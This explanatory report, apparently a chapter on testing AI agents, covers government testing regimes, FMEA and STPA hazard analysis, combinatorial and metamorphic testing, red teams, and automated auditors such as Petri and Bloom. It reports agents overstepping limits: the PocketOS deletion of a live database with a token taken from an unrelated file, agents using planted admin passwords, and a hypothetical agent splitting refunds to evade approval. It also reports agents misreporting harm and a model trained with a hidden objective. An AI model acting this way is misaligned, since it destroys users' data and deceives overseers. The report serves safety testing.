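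### The US federal government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it.

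Developers can choose whether to take part. Those that do can ask the government to assess a model that is still in development. If the model crosses the threshold, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom they select together with the government. The order sets no waiting period before public release, and the section explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

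A high score in this process means that a model is good at hacking, not that it has failed a test in the usual sense. The government then invites the developer to share the model with it early. The benchmarks don't measure whether the model's safeguards would stop a criminal from using that skill, or whether an agent built on the model would respect a spending limit. Taking part also doesn't protect a developer from other federal powers, such as those the government used against Anthropic in June.

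Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that a White House official said the framework was complete and on time, with talks on the next steps under way. The benchmarks are classified, so a developer can't check its own model against the threshold before approaching the government, and outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible.

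This secrecy makes the choice of who applies the standard more important. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is faulty, nobody outside has the position and expertise to notice. Liu also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although that choice determines which firms get powerful models first.

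The order requires the NSA director to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. This is only a partial safeguard, because all three are government officials and the NSA still makes the final decision. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, while cleared agencies would still make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on government sponsors, and Liu's complaint is that the government is checking its own work. The centres would be more likely than the NSA alone to catch a technical error, but their dependence might make them less likely to press the point if the agency disagreed.

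### Britain's case against compulsory tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests advanced models under voluntary arrangements with their developers. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed making this testing a legal duty. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his main concern was that Britain might legislate and then find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a regulator.

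Three weeks earlier, a cross-party committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had taken a different view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It points out that AISI is not a regulator. Developers don't have to show AISI new models before release, or act when its assessment of a model differs from their own. The committee wants legal powers of access, independent checks on developers' safety claims and a power to stop a release. It also wants the government to define which harms and risks are acceptable, which would supply the pass mark that other rules leave out. But it accepts that most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

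Its chair, Liam Byrne, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU already has a law that binds foreign developers, but its market is much larger, so a developer would give up more by leaving it. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith uses the figures to argue that regulation is already slowing access. But Britain had no AI law, and the EU's figure was only four percentage points higher. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may account for part of both figures. A power to block releases could also put developers off more than the EU's rules have. Still, the figures are more consistent with delays to some models than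 with the general loss of access that Reynolds described.

His government has also sought a narrower power, tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith reads it far more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The government planned further regulations and a consultation with industry, so the amendment alone doesn't settle which developers would have to test what.

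### Singapore's advice on agents

Of the governments covered here, only Singapore's has testing guidance written specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and is meant for any organisation that deploys agents, regardless of its size or who trained the model.

It recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions before deployment and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also advises organisations to test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows their policies and uses its tools correctly. Testers should examine the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer. They should run the tests in conditions that resemble real use and repeat them with varied data.

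A refund company that followed this advice would have a good chance of catching the split refund, because it would check whether the agent followed the approval policy across a whole series of payments. But the framework doesn't set a maximum failure rate, require an outside tester, or prohibit a company from launching after poor results.

### Which rules reach the refund agent

The refund agent would probably not have to undergo any compulsory tests. Handling refunds is not among the AI Act's listed high-risk uses. The agent isn't a safety component either, because the Omnibus excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as service efficiency or automation. California and New York regulate developers of the largest models and focus on catastrophic risks. The 40 or so split refunds the company should expect each month would total about 24,000 euros, even if it recovered nothing, which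 is far below those laws' billion-dollar damage threshold. The American benchmarks measure hacking ability, and AISI concentrates on the most advanced models.

The company does have one new duty under the AI Act, which is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the EU has not postponed the transparency rules for systems that deal directly with people. The company could fully comply by adding one sentence at the top of the chat window, without checking whether the agent pays customers twice.

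The refund company's supplier has more duties. If the rented model is powerful enough, EU rules require its developer to test it and to tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limitations. That information could help the refund company decide what to test. But the developer's tests cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and the developer has never seen the refund company's payment tool. Training the model further on old customer messages wouldn't normally shift the developer's duties onto the refund company. The Commission's guidelines set the usual cut-off at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than a refund company would use.

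If the company let the agent decide which customers are creditworthy enough for instalments, that function would probably count as credit scoring. From December 2027 it would then need a risk assessment, thresholds fixed in advance and tests of how it handles faults, so the company would have to look for at least some edge cases. SB 53 instead makes the developers it covers disclose the assessments they chose to carry out, so a developer with a narrow framework can comply without searching widely.

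Even without a government requirement, the online shops that use the agent could require such a search. They lose money when it pays a refund twice, so they have a reason to ask how it handles timeouts and foreign currencies before they sign a contract. They could follow Article 9's method and write into the contract a maximum rate of duplicate and unapproved refunds, though they would have to choose that rate themselves. The contract could also give them a right to see the test records.

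## Listing what the system could cause

A shop can write a maximum rate of duplicate refunds into its contract only if somebody has thought of duplicate refunds. Most teams list possible harms informally. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that only about 7 or 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover areas such as security, speed and recovery from faults. The companies that build the most powerful models all publish safety frameworks, but Mylius (2025) found in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that the frameworks did not describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards.

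Safety engineers have two well-established methods for listing what a system could cause. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they start from the parts of the system and work out what happens if each one fails. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the losses people want to avoid and work out which actions could lead to them, even if every part works.

### Starting from parts that fail

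Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, at first for military equipment. An analyst divides the system into parts or steps and lists the ways each can fail, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the analyst records the cause and the effect, then scores severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time) from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

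One failure mode of the refund system's payment service is a late confirmation. The agent then orders the refund again, and the shop pays twice. The company might give this a 4 for severity because the sums are small, a 5 for occurrence, and a 7 for detection because the agent reports success. The risk priority number is 4 × 5 × 7 = 140.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI by looking for failures in data, models, tools, people and governance as well. An unclear procedure for reporting problems, for example, affects whether anyone notices a technical fault. A trial in radiotherapy suggests this wider search is worthwhile. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) examined an AI system that plans radiation treatment. Experts had already analysed it twice and found 68 failure modes in one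 type of plan and 290 in the wider system. Nair's team asked four language models for more and got 190 suggestions. After the team removed duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, 79 new failure modes remained.

Most of the 79 were minor, but three scored above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. All three concerned people's responsibilities. In the worst, which scored 360, a staff member skips the manual check because the software seems to have done it already.

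Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works less well for problems that occur without any part failing. In the split refund, the payment tool and the payment service both worked as designed, so an analyst who asked how each part could break might never have listed the problem.

### Starting from losses

The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in the early 2000s that safety depends on how people, software and equipment interact, and she later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with John Thomas. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes STPA's four steps and applies them to three AI systems: a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators for artists.

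The analyst first lists the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) identify losses by asking what each affected person values, then treating the failure to keep or get it as a loss. A shop values its money and a customer values getting her money back, so the losses include the shop paying a refund it doesn't owe and the customer never receiving hers. One hazard that could lead to the shop's loss is having two payment requests for the same refund in progress at once.

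The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. At the refund company, a manager sets the limit and approves large refunds. The agent orders payments and edits records, and the payment tool passes those orders to the provider. Confirmations and error messages come back to the agent. The diagram reveals that the manager never sees a split refund and that the agent gets no information about a request still in progress.

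The analyst then takes each action in the diagram and asks when it would be unsafe to do it, not to do it, or to do it too early, too late or in the wrong order. STPA also covers stopping an action too soon or continuing it too long, which applies to continuous actions such as braking. For a payment, the nearest equivalent is repeating it. Each entry has to include the circumstances, because ordering a refund is harmless in itself. A complete entry would be "The agent orders a refund again while the first request is still in progress, so the shop may pay twice."

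Finally, the analyst works out why this might happen. The agent may treat the first request as lost, or its instructions may require it to close every case within five minutes. The analyst can also restate each hazard as a rule that forbids it, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends. Here the rule is that no refund may have two payment requests in progress, which a tester can check directly.

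Programmers routinely run a project's tests after fixing a bug, but this can destroy data if the tests use a live database. Replit's assistant deleted a database that development work shared with the live site. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the incident so that running the tests would wipe the shared database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions. In 15 control sessions, the agents also ran the tests, but on a temporary database, and no data was lost.

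Other teams have found hazards this way that a list of component faults could easily omit. Doshi and colleagues analysed an agent that moved a work meeting because it clashed with the user's appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, and then gave a colleague the reason by email. Each tool had worked properly. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and found that the tool could email a report that still contained unresolved errors. Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. These are demonstrations by researchers who favour the method, and none shows that companies using STPA have fewer accidents.

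### Rating the refund agent's unsafe actions

A list can easily grow longer than a team can test, so analysts rate its entries. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapt four levels of severity from an American military standard:

- Catastrophic: the failure undermines the whole process, and automated work must stop.
- Critical: the results are materially wrong, and a person must review them before anyone relies on them.
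- Marginal: the results are worse but usable, and people check samples.
- Negligible: the effect is minimal, and software can handle it.

Reversibility needs a separate rating because it depends heavily on the setup the AI system works in. The refund company could ask whether it can undo the damage alone, only with outside help, or not at all. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), agents worked with nine kinds of database in their default settings. The share of runs that permanently destroyed original records ranged from zero with Apache Cassandra, which saves a copy before it drops a table, to 11% with Valkey. Part of Valkey's figure came from how the researchers had arranged its data, but that arrangement is also part of the setup, and a company can change it.

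The table applies these ratings to five of the refund agent's possible actions. The ratings are judgments, and another company might reasonably choose different ones.

| Unsafe action | Consequence | Who bears it | Severity | Reversibility | Test that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out: splits a refund to get past the limit | Large claims go through unchecked, including false ones | Shop | Critical | Needs the customer's help | Reject a 600-euro refund, then add up all payments on the order |
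| Withheld: announces a refund but never orders it | Customer goes without money she is owed | Customer | Critical | Company can pay late, but cannot undo a bill she missed | Make the payment tool return an error, then compare the agent's message with the payment records |
| Mistimed: pays while the bank is handling a dispute | Customer receives the money twice | Shop | Marginal | Needs the customer's or bank's help | Open a dispute on the order before the customer asks for a refund |
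| Repeated: orders the refund again after a timeout | Customer receives the money twice and may look like a fraudster | Shop, then customer | Marginal, or critical if the shop blocks her account | Needs the customer's help; a blocked account may cause lasting trouble | Delay the payment for longer than the agent waits, with the fraud checks running |
| Carried out on the wrong record: overwrites one customer's details with another's | Customer loses her order history and proof of purchase | Customer and shop | Critical | Company needs an intact backup | Ask the agent to merge duplicate accounts when two customers share a name, then try to restore the old records |

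### Tracing effects beyond the first

The repeated refund has two severity ratings because a later effect is worse than the first. If the agent refunds the broken 40-euro kettle twice, the shop loses 40 euros. That night, the shop's fraud software finds two refunds on one order and flags the customer, and another program blocks every flagged account. A week later, she asks for a refund on a faulty toaster. The agent reads "suspected fraud" on her record and refuses. Its own mistake has led it to deny a refund to a customer who was owed one and had done nothing wrong.

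To trace such a chain, the analyst asks at each step which person or program receives the changed information and what happens next without anyone's approval. The analyst can stop where a reliable check would catch the problem, or where the company has no further influence. If an employee reviews every fraud flag and can see the agent's duplicate orders, the chain probably ends there. A tester should still confirm this by including the fraud software in the test and having the same customer return with a second request. A grader that looked only at the first day's payments would record only a loss of 40 euros.

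### The PocketOS deletion

A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

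According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate area for trying out changes, when it found that some login credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for an access token (a password for programs), found one in an unrelated file, and sent one deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, without checking whether the live system used that volume. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them.

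The agent's permissions made that mistake disastrous. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation, and the backups on the same volume were lost too. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) notes that PocketOS had instructions against such an action but no technical control to enforce them.

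In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the command and the powerful token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, but Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, though the option wasn't obvious when creating one. Crane could find only a three-month-old backup, but Abdelwahab says that Railway also kept copies elsewhere and later recovered all the data. Both men had a company to defend, and Crane wrote before the recovery. Railway has since made deletions through that interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website.

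Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but an agent's explanation after the fact is weak evidence. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash ended 77 of 136 harmful sessions with a message that omitted or denied the harm. The command and the token's permissions are better evidence of what happened.

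An FMEA of the database might well have missed this case because nothing failed. It would have included storage failure, with the backups as the remedy. Here, the token worked, Railway's interface carried out the command as written, and Railway had even warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

The most useful entry in a hazard list would have been "the agent can reach a credential that can delete live data". That hazard existed before the agent did anything. To test for it, somebody could have tried to delete an empty volume with each token in the agent's files. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, so this test would probably have prevented the deletion whatever the model did. A second entry, "one action can remove both the data and the backups", can be tested just as simply by deleting a practice volume and trying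 to restore it.

An STPA entry for the model's part would be "the agent deletes storage to get past an error". A tester could give the agent a staging task with a wrong password, leave a powerful but fake token in an unrelated file, and see whether the agent uses the token. There was good reason to list this, because Anthropic reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" in its system card for Opus 4.6, though not enough to affect its decision to release the model. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a more specific warning about "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use.

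Even a well-chosen test can miss such behaviour. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database and designed one task to see whether agents with restricted permissions would use it. No agent found the password in 288 runs of that task, but agents came across it during other tasks and used it in 24 of 4,032 runs. One small model saw the password in 70 runs and used it in 20 of them.

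The consequences for PocketOS went beyond the database. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were still being charged although their accounts no longer existed in the restored data. Railway later recovered the records, but the rental firms and their customers had already been disrupted.

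### Where the lists fall short

Multiplying scores can hide how uncertain they are. The refund company gave late confirmations a 5 for occurrence, which produced a total of 140. With a 3, the total would have been 84, below the radiotherapy study's threshold of 125. The company has no failure rate to base that score on before release, so whether the problem counts as high-risk depends on a guess. Nair and colleagues found that language models gave the 79 new failure modes an average total of 110, while experts gave them 36. The two roughly agreed about frequency but disagreed about severity and detection. Multiplication can also give very different problems the same total. A disaster scored 10 × 2 × 2 and a nuisance scored 2 × 4 × 5 both come to 40.

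One response is to sort by severity first, so that a low guess about likelihood cannot push a critical failure down the list. When Boston and colleagues tried this on an early-stage auditing agent, their rules sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 marginal ones to automated tracking. However, the rules could sort only what the monitors detected, and the monitors could not distinguish documents in which the team had planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the agent's stages fitted together hid the difference. Another response is to choose precautions that do not depend on likelihood. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists several, including dividing a system into compartments so that damage cannot spread. For example, the refund company could pay refunds from an account that holds only one day's money.

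Analysts also tend to list the dangers they know. Wang and colleagues found that 88 of 89 attacks on AI products demonstrated by researchers involved an adversary, but 62 of the 72 incidents that had caused real harm did not. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database, and taking a major step without the approval or limits that would have applied to a person. A security team working from its own experience could therefore spend most of its time on hostile customers and overlook ordinary timeouts. Incident reports help correct this, though they over-represent the kinds of failure that people write about. Language models can suggest further entries, but 44 of the 190 they suggested for the radiotherapy planner were meaningless or irrelevant.

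Some harms can't be seen in a single run. The refund agent might refuse slightly more claims from customers who write in a second language, giving a plausible reason each time. A tester would see the pattern only by comparing many matched requests. Other effects take months to appear, such as shop staff forgetting how to judge a refund themselves. Rismani and colleagues found that STPA can reveal harms that accumulate from separate small problems. They also point out that engineers agree that a crashing aeroplane is unsafe, but people often disagree about what counts as harm from an AI system, so choosing which losses to consider at the start partly means deciding whose interests matter.

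For that reason, practitioners bring in people from outside the development team. For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues interviewed eight experts and held a workshop with 15 participants. Nair and colleagues took their ten highest-rated failures to two groups of clinical users in South Africa. The users said local checks made several of the failures unlikely, but they worried about accidentally exporting the wrong treatment plan, which the team had ranked only ninth. Neither team mainly consulted the people who would bear the harm, such as patients. The refund company could do better by asking customers whose accounts a shop has wrongly blocked. They might tell it that the form for contesting a block requires a login.

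## Searching for the edge cases

The refund company's hazard list shows that its agent could pay a customer twice, but not which orders, messages and faults would make that happen. To find out, testers can use rules to work through the possibilities, reuse old cases, ask experts to attack the system, or have software choose each new test based on the result of the last one.

### Boundary values

Programmers often make mistakes at limits, for example by writing "more than" where they meant "at least", so testers try values at each limit and on both sides of it. For the refund agent, these include 499.99, 500.00 and 500.01 euros, the last day of the return period and the day after, and a refund of zero.

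One unexpected value can cause a disaster. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives two examples. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, and its software could not convert the larger number. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in a database field made the software divide by zero, which crashed the network and disabled the ship.

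An agent also has limits that nobody wrote down as a number. If its instructions allow refunds on "recent" orders, the tester has to find the agent's actual cutoff. If the agent refunds an order from 20 days ago and refuses one from 60, the tester tries 40 and keeps narrowing the range. The cutoff may change with the customer's wording, and tests that vary one condition at a time won't reveal that.

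### Combinations of conditions

To test combinations, the company first chooses the conditions that seem likely to matter and a few values for each. If a condition, such as the amount, has many values, the company picks one from each range that the agent should treat the same way.

| Condition | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Refund, converted to euros | 40; 499.99; 500.01; 5,000 |
| Currency of the order | Euro; pound; Swiss franc; yen |
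| Exchange rate during the task | Steady; rising; falling; unavailable |
| Payment service | Working; slow; rejecting requests; down |
| Bank dispute | None; open; won by the customer; withdrawn |
| Order | On its way; delivered; partly refunded; fully refunded |
| Customer's account | New; long-standing; flagged for fraud; same name as another customer's |
| Customer's message | Polite; angry; in a second language; self-contradictory |

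Eight conditions with four values each give 4^8 = 65,536 cases. Instead of testing every case, the company can test every pair of values. A test with a Swiss order, a slow payment service and an open dispute covers three pairs, and a test that sets all eight conditions covers 28. There are 28 × 16 = 448 pairs, so the company needs at least 16 tests.

Sixteen tests aren't enough, though. With only 16, every pair of values would have to occur exactly once, and every single value in exactly four tests. The first test would then share its amount with three other tests, its currency with three more, and so on for all eight conditions. These would all have to be different tests, because a test that shared two values with the first would repeat a pair. That would require 24 other tests, but there are only 15. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that real test sets can be two to three times the theoretical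 minimum, which here means up to 48 tests. Software can generate such a set, called a covering array, but the tester has to mark impossible pairs. For example, an order in euros has no exchange rate. If a test contains an impossible pair, the company can't run it to check the other pairs in it either.

A test set that covers every pair of values can still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values combine, such as an order in pounds, an open dispute and a payment service that is down. Any three conditions have 64 combinations of values, so 40 tests cover at most 40 of them, and covering them all takes at least 64 tests. Covering every combination of four values takes at least 256. Even if the company needed three times that many, it would run 768 tests, about 1% of the 65,536 possible combinations.

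Whether testing every pair of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. The US standards institute NIST studied this for ordinary software between 1999 and 2004. Kuhn and colleagues, from NIST and NASA, examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In one of these, which covered 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing every pair would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs exposed only about half the bugs in some components of a NASA spacecraft's planning software.

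NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing combinations of four to six values for strong assurance, but warns that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. The evidence also comes from failures that someone noticed and explained, so it may under-represent failures that require an unusual combination of values.

Nobody has shown that the rule holds for AI systems in general. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* describes a project still developing ways to measure how well tests cover an AI system's possible inputs. The most encouraging result comes from a 2023 comparison on automated driving by Klück and colleagues, which NIST lists among its examples. Testing combinations of three values found every type of fault under study, while random testing and guided search sometimes missed some.

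The results are less encouraging for models that answer questions about pictures. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) degraded the pictures, altered the spelling or layout of the questions, and then did both together in 400 combinations per question. It tested four fairly small models. The two best failed at least one combination on 26 to 29% of the questions where they had passed every separate test. Yet they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions, so an average would have hidden the problem.

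Wan and Wang then treated the type and strength of each alteration as four conditions and tried sets of 25 tests that covered every pair. These sets found only 53 to 57% of the vulnerable questions, while starting with the strongest alterations found 65 to 68%. The experiment had only four conditions, so it can't show how many would matter in a larger system, but it shows that covering every pair can miss many vulnerable questions.

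An agent that handles refunds is even harder to test. Kuhn and colleagues caution that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events, and the split refund and the repeated payment both depend on it. Because the agent's actions vary from run to run, testers have to run each combination several times. If a repeated payment happens in one run out of five, ten runs still have an 11% chance of missing it.

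### Pairs that ought to give the same result

Testers may not know the right answer to a case they have chosen. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, avoids this problem by comparing two runs. The tester changes the input in a way that should leave the result the same, or change it predictably, and checks whether it does. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) uses squares as an example. A tester who doesn't know the square of a number can still check that the program gives the same result for its negative.

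The refund company could write one complaint about a broken kettle politely, angrily and in a learner's English. All three versions should get the same refund. Adding an unrelated old order to the account shouldn't change the refund, and returning two identical kettles instead of one should double it. The company can run these tests without deciding what the correct refund is. Comparing the three versions would also help reveal the slight bias against second-language customers, which no single run can show.

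The largest trial on language models, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), applied 36 such rules in about 560,000 tests of three models. According to Terragni, the models broke a rule in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for some rules. When the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real. The rest were false alarms, for example because the change had altered the meaning or because both answers were acceptable. The models, including GPT-4, are now several generations old, so the method's false alarms are probably more informative than the models' failure rate.

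The refund company can expect fewer false alarms if it compares payments instead of wording, because amounts can be compared exactly. It still has to run both versions more than once, because the agent might treat the same message differently by chance. The method's main weakness is that it misses errors common to both runs. For example, if the agent pays all three customers twice, the refunds match and the test passes.

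### Old cases and expert attackers

The online shops have years of refund records from when employees did this work. Testers can remove the customers' personal details and replay the difficult cases, such as those that employees passed to a manager or that ended in a bank dispute. The records also show connections that a tester might not think of, such as the rise in disputes after an outage. But they contain few failures that only an agent would cause. For example, an agent may resend a payment that timed out, when an employee might have called the payment provider.

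Incidents elsewhere can fill part of that gap. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends them as a source of test scenarios. The refund company, for instance, could base a test on the PocketOS deletion by leaving an administrator's password in the notes on an order.

Failures of earlier models can also help testers find those of a new one. Wan and Wang ranked their combinations by how often they had caused other models to fail, then tried the top 25 on a new model and new pictures. This found about 80% of the vulnerable questions, while methods that used no history found at most 68%. A company that keeps its old test results can therefore use them to choose its first tests of a new model, though that model may fail in ways that none of the old ones did.

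Expert red teams are better at finding unprecedented failures because they can follow up anything odd. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective. The teams' tactics included asking the model to rate its own personality, writing the beginning of its answer in the hope that it would go on to reveal a secret, and cataloguing quirks such as chocolate in a sushi recipe.

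For the refund agent, a red team might include a fraud investigator, someone who knows the payment provider's system, and a former customer-service employee. If they noticed that the agent gives in after a third complaint, they could test whether it also does so for a larger sum. However, skilled people are expensive, and two teams may search in very different ways. Because security experts tend to concentrate on hostile customers, the company could ask its team to spend half its time playing honest but frustrated customers.

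### Automated auditors

An automated auditor uses AI models to do some of a red team's work faster than any group of people could. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user, invents any tool replies, and talks to the target model over many turns. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another approach. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript.

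Petri 2.0 followed in January 2026, with 181 seed instructions. Anthropic had two auditor models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, run each instruction once on each target, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then each scored every transcript, so GPT-5.1 also judged conversations it had conducted. Anthropic doesn't report how often these judges agreed with people. It says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their size depends on a largely arbitrary choice of scenarios. A model that fails often in an audit therefore may not fail often in ordinary use.

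The same tests showed that a scenario can be too subtle. When Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, some models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative. In the transcripts, these models often seemed to have missed the opportunity to misbehave, which now appeared later and among ordinary material. If the refund agent never notices the administrator's password in the order notes, the company hasn't learned whether the agent would use it.

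Petri is for exploring what a model might do. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a companion tool that examines one behaviour in depth, in four stages. For example, the refund company could give it the description "splits a refund to avoid the approval limit".

1. A model works out what the description means and how the behaviour might come about.
2. It writes detailed scenarios. In one, a customer returns a 600-euro washing machine on a Saturday evening, with no manager on duty until Monday.
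3. It plays the customer and the tools, adapting to what the agent does, until the agent splits the refund or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and encouraging users' delusions. They generated three sets of 100 scenarios for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations. If a judge model scored a conversation 7 or more, they counted it as showing the behaviour. To check the judge, they scored 40 other transcripts by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the transcripts much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Forty transcripts is a small sample, and the researchers had refined their prompts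 by studying these models' mistakes. Other judges and behaviours therefore need their own check.

They also instructed models to show ten different quirks and tested whether Bloom could tell these models from unaltered ones. It could for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed just as often.

The choice of auditor can matter as much as the choice of target. In one test, a model was altered to become more cheerful as a conversation went on. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the auditor, the altered and unaltered models' scores differed by about six points out of ten, but with GPT-5 they differed by only one. A company that used the weaker auditor could easily conclude that its agent behaved well when the auditor had only failed to provoke the behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues also warn that Bloom is less suited to checking facts, such as whether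 somebody completed a task. A double payment, for example, is better checked against a ledger than by a judge reading a conversation with invented tool replies.

The newer versions deal with part of this. Later in 2026, Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes how Bloom now turns a description into scenarios, which Petri's auditor runs and its judge scores. An add-on called Dish replaces the bare model with a real agent program. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the agent runs in a sealed-off environment and supplies its own instructions and tools, so the auditor no longer makes them up. Dish works with coding agents, and the refund company would have to connect its own agent and payment tool in a similar way.

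### Steering a simulator towards failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail. Aerospace engineers developed it in the 2010s to test equipment that prevents aircraft collisions. It needs a simulator in which chance events, such as gusts of wind or slow payments, each have a stated probability. A search algorithm chooses these events instead of drawing them at random. After each run, it scores how near the system came to failing and how probable the chosen events were, then tries variations on the highest-scoring runs.

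Suppose a payment request has a 2% chance of timing out, and the customer has a 20% chance of writing again within a minute. The algorithm finds that the agent pays twice if one request times out and the customer then writes again, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.2, or one in 250. It also finds a double payment after three timeouts in a row, which has a probability of one in 125,000. It ranks the first path higher because it is more likely, and the company should fix that one first.

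The algorithm can steer the search well only if it can measure how close a run is to failure. For double payments, it could count the requests in progress for the same refund. But an agent may delete a record without any such warning, and then the search does little better than chance. The result also depends on the probabilities in the simulator. If its designers treat outages and impatient customers as unrelated, the algorithm will underestimate how likely they are to occur together.

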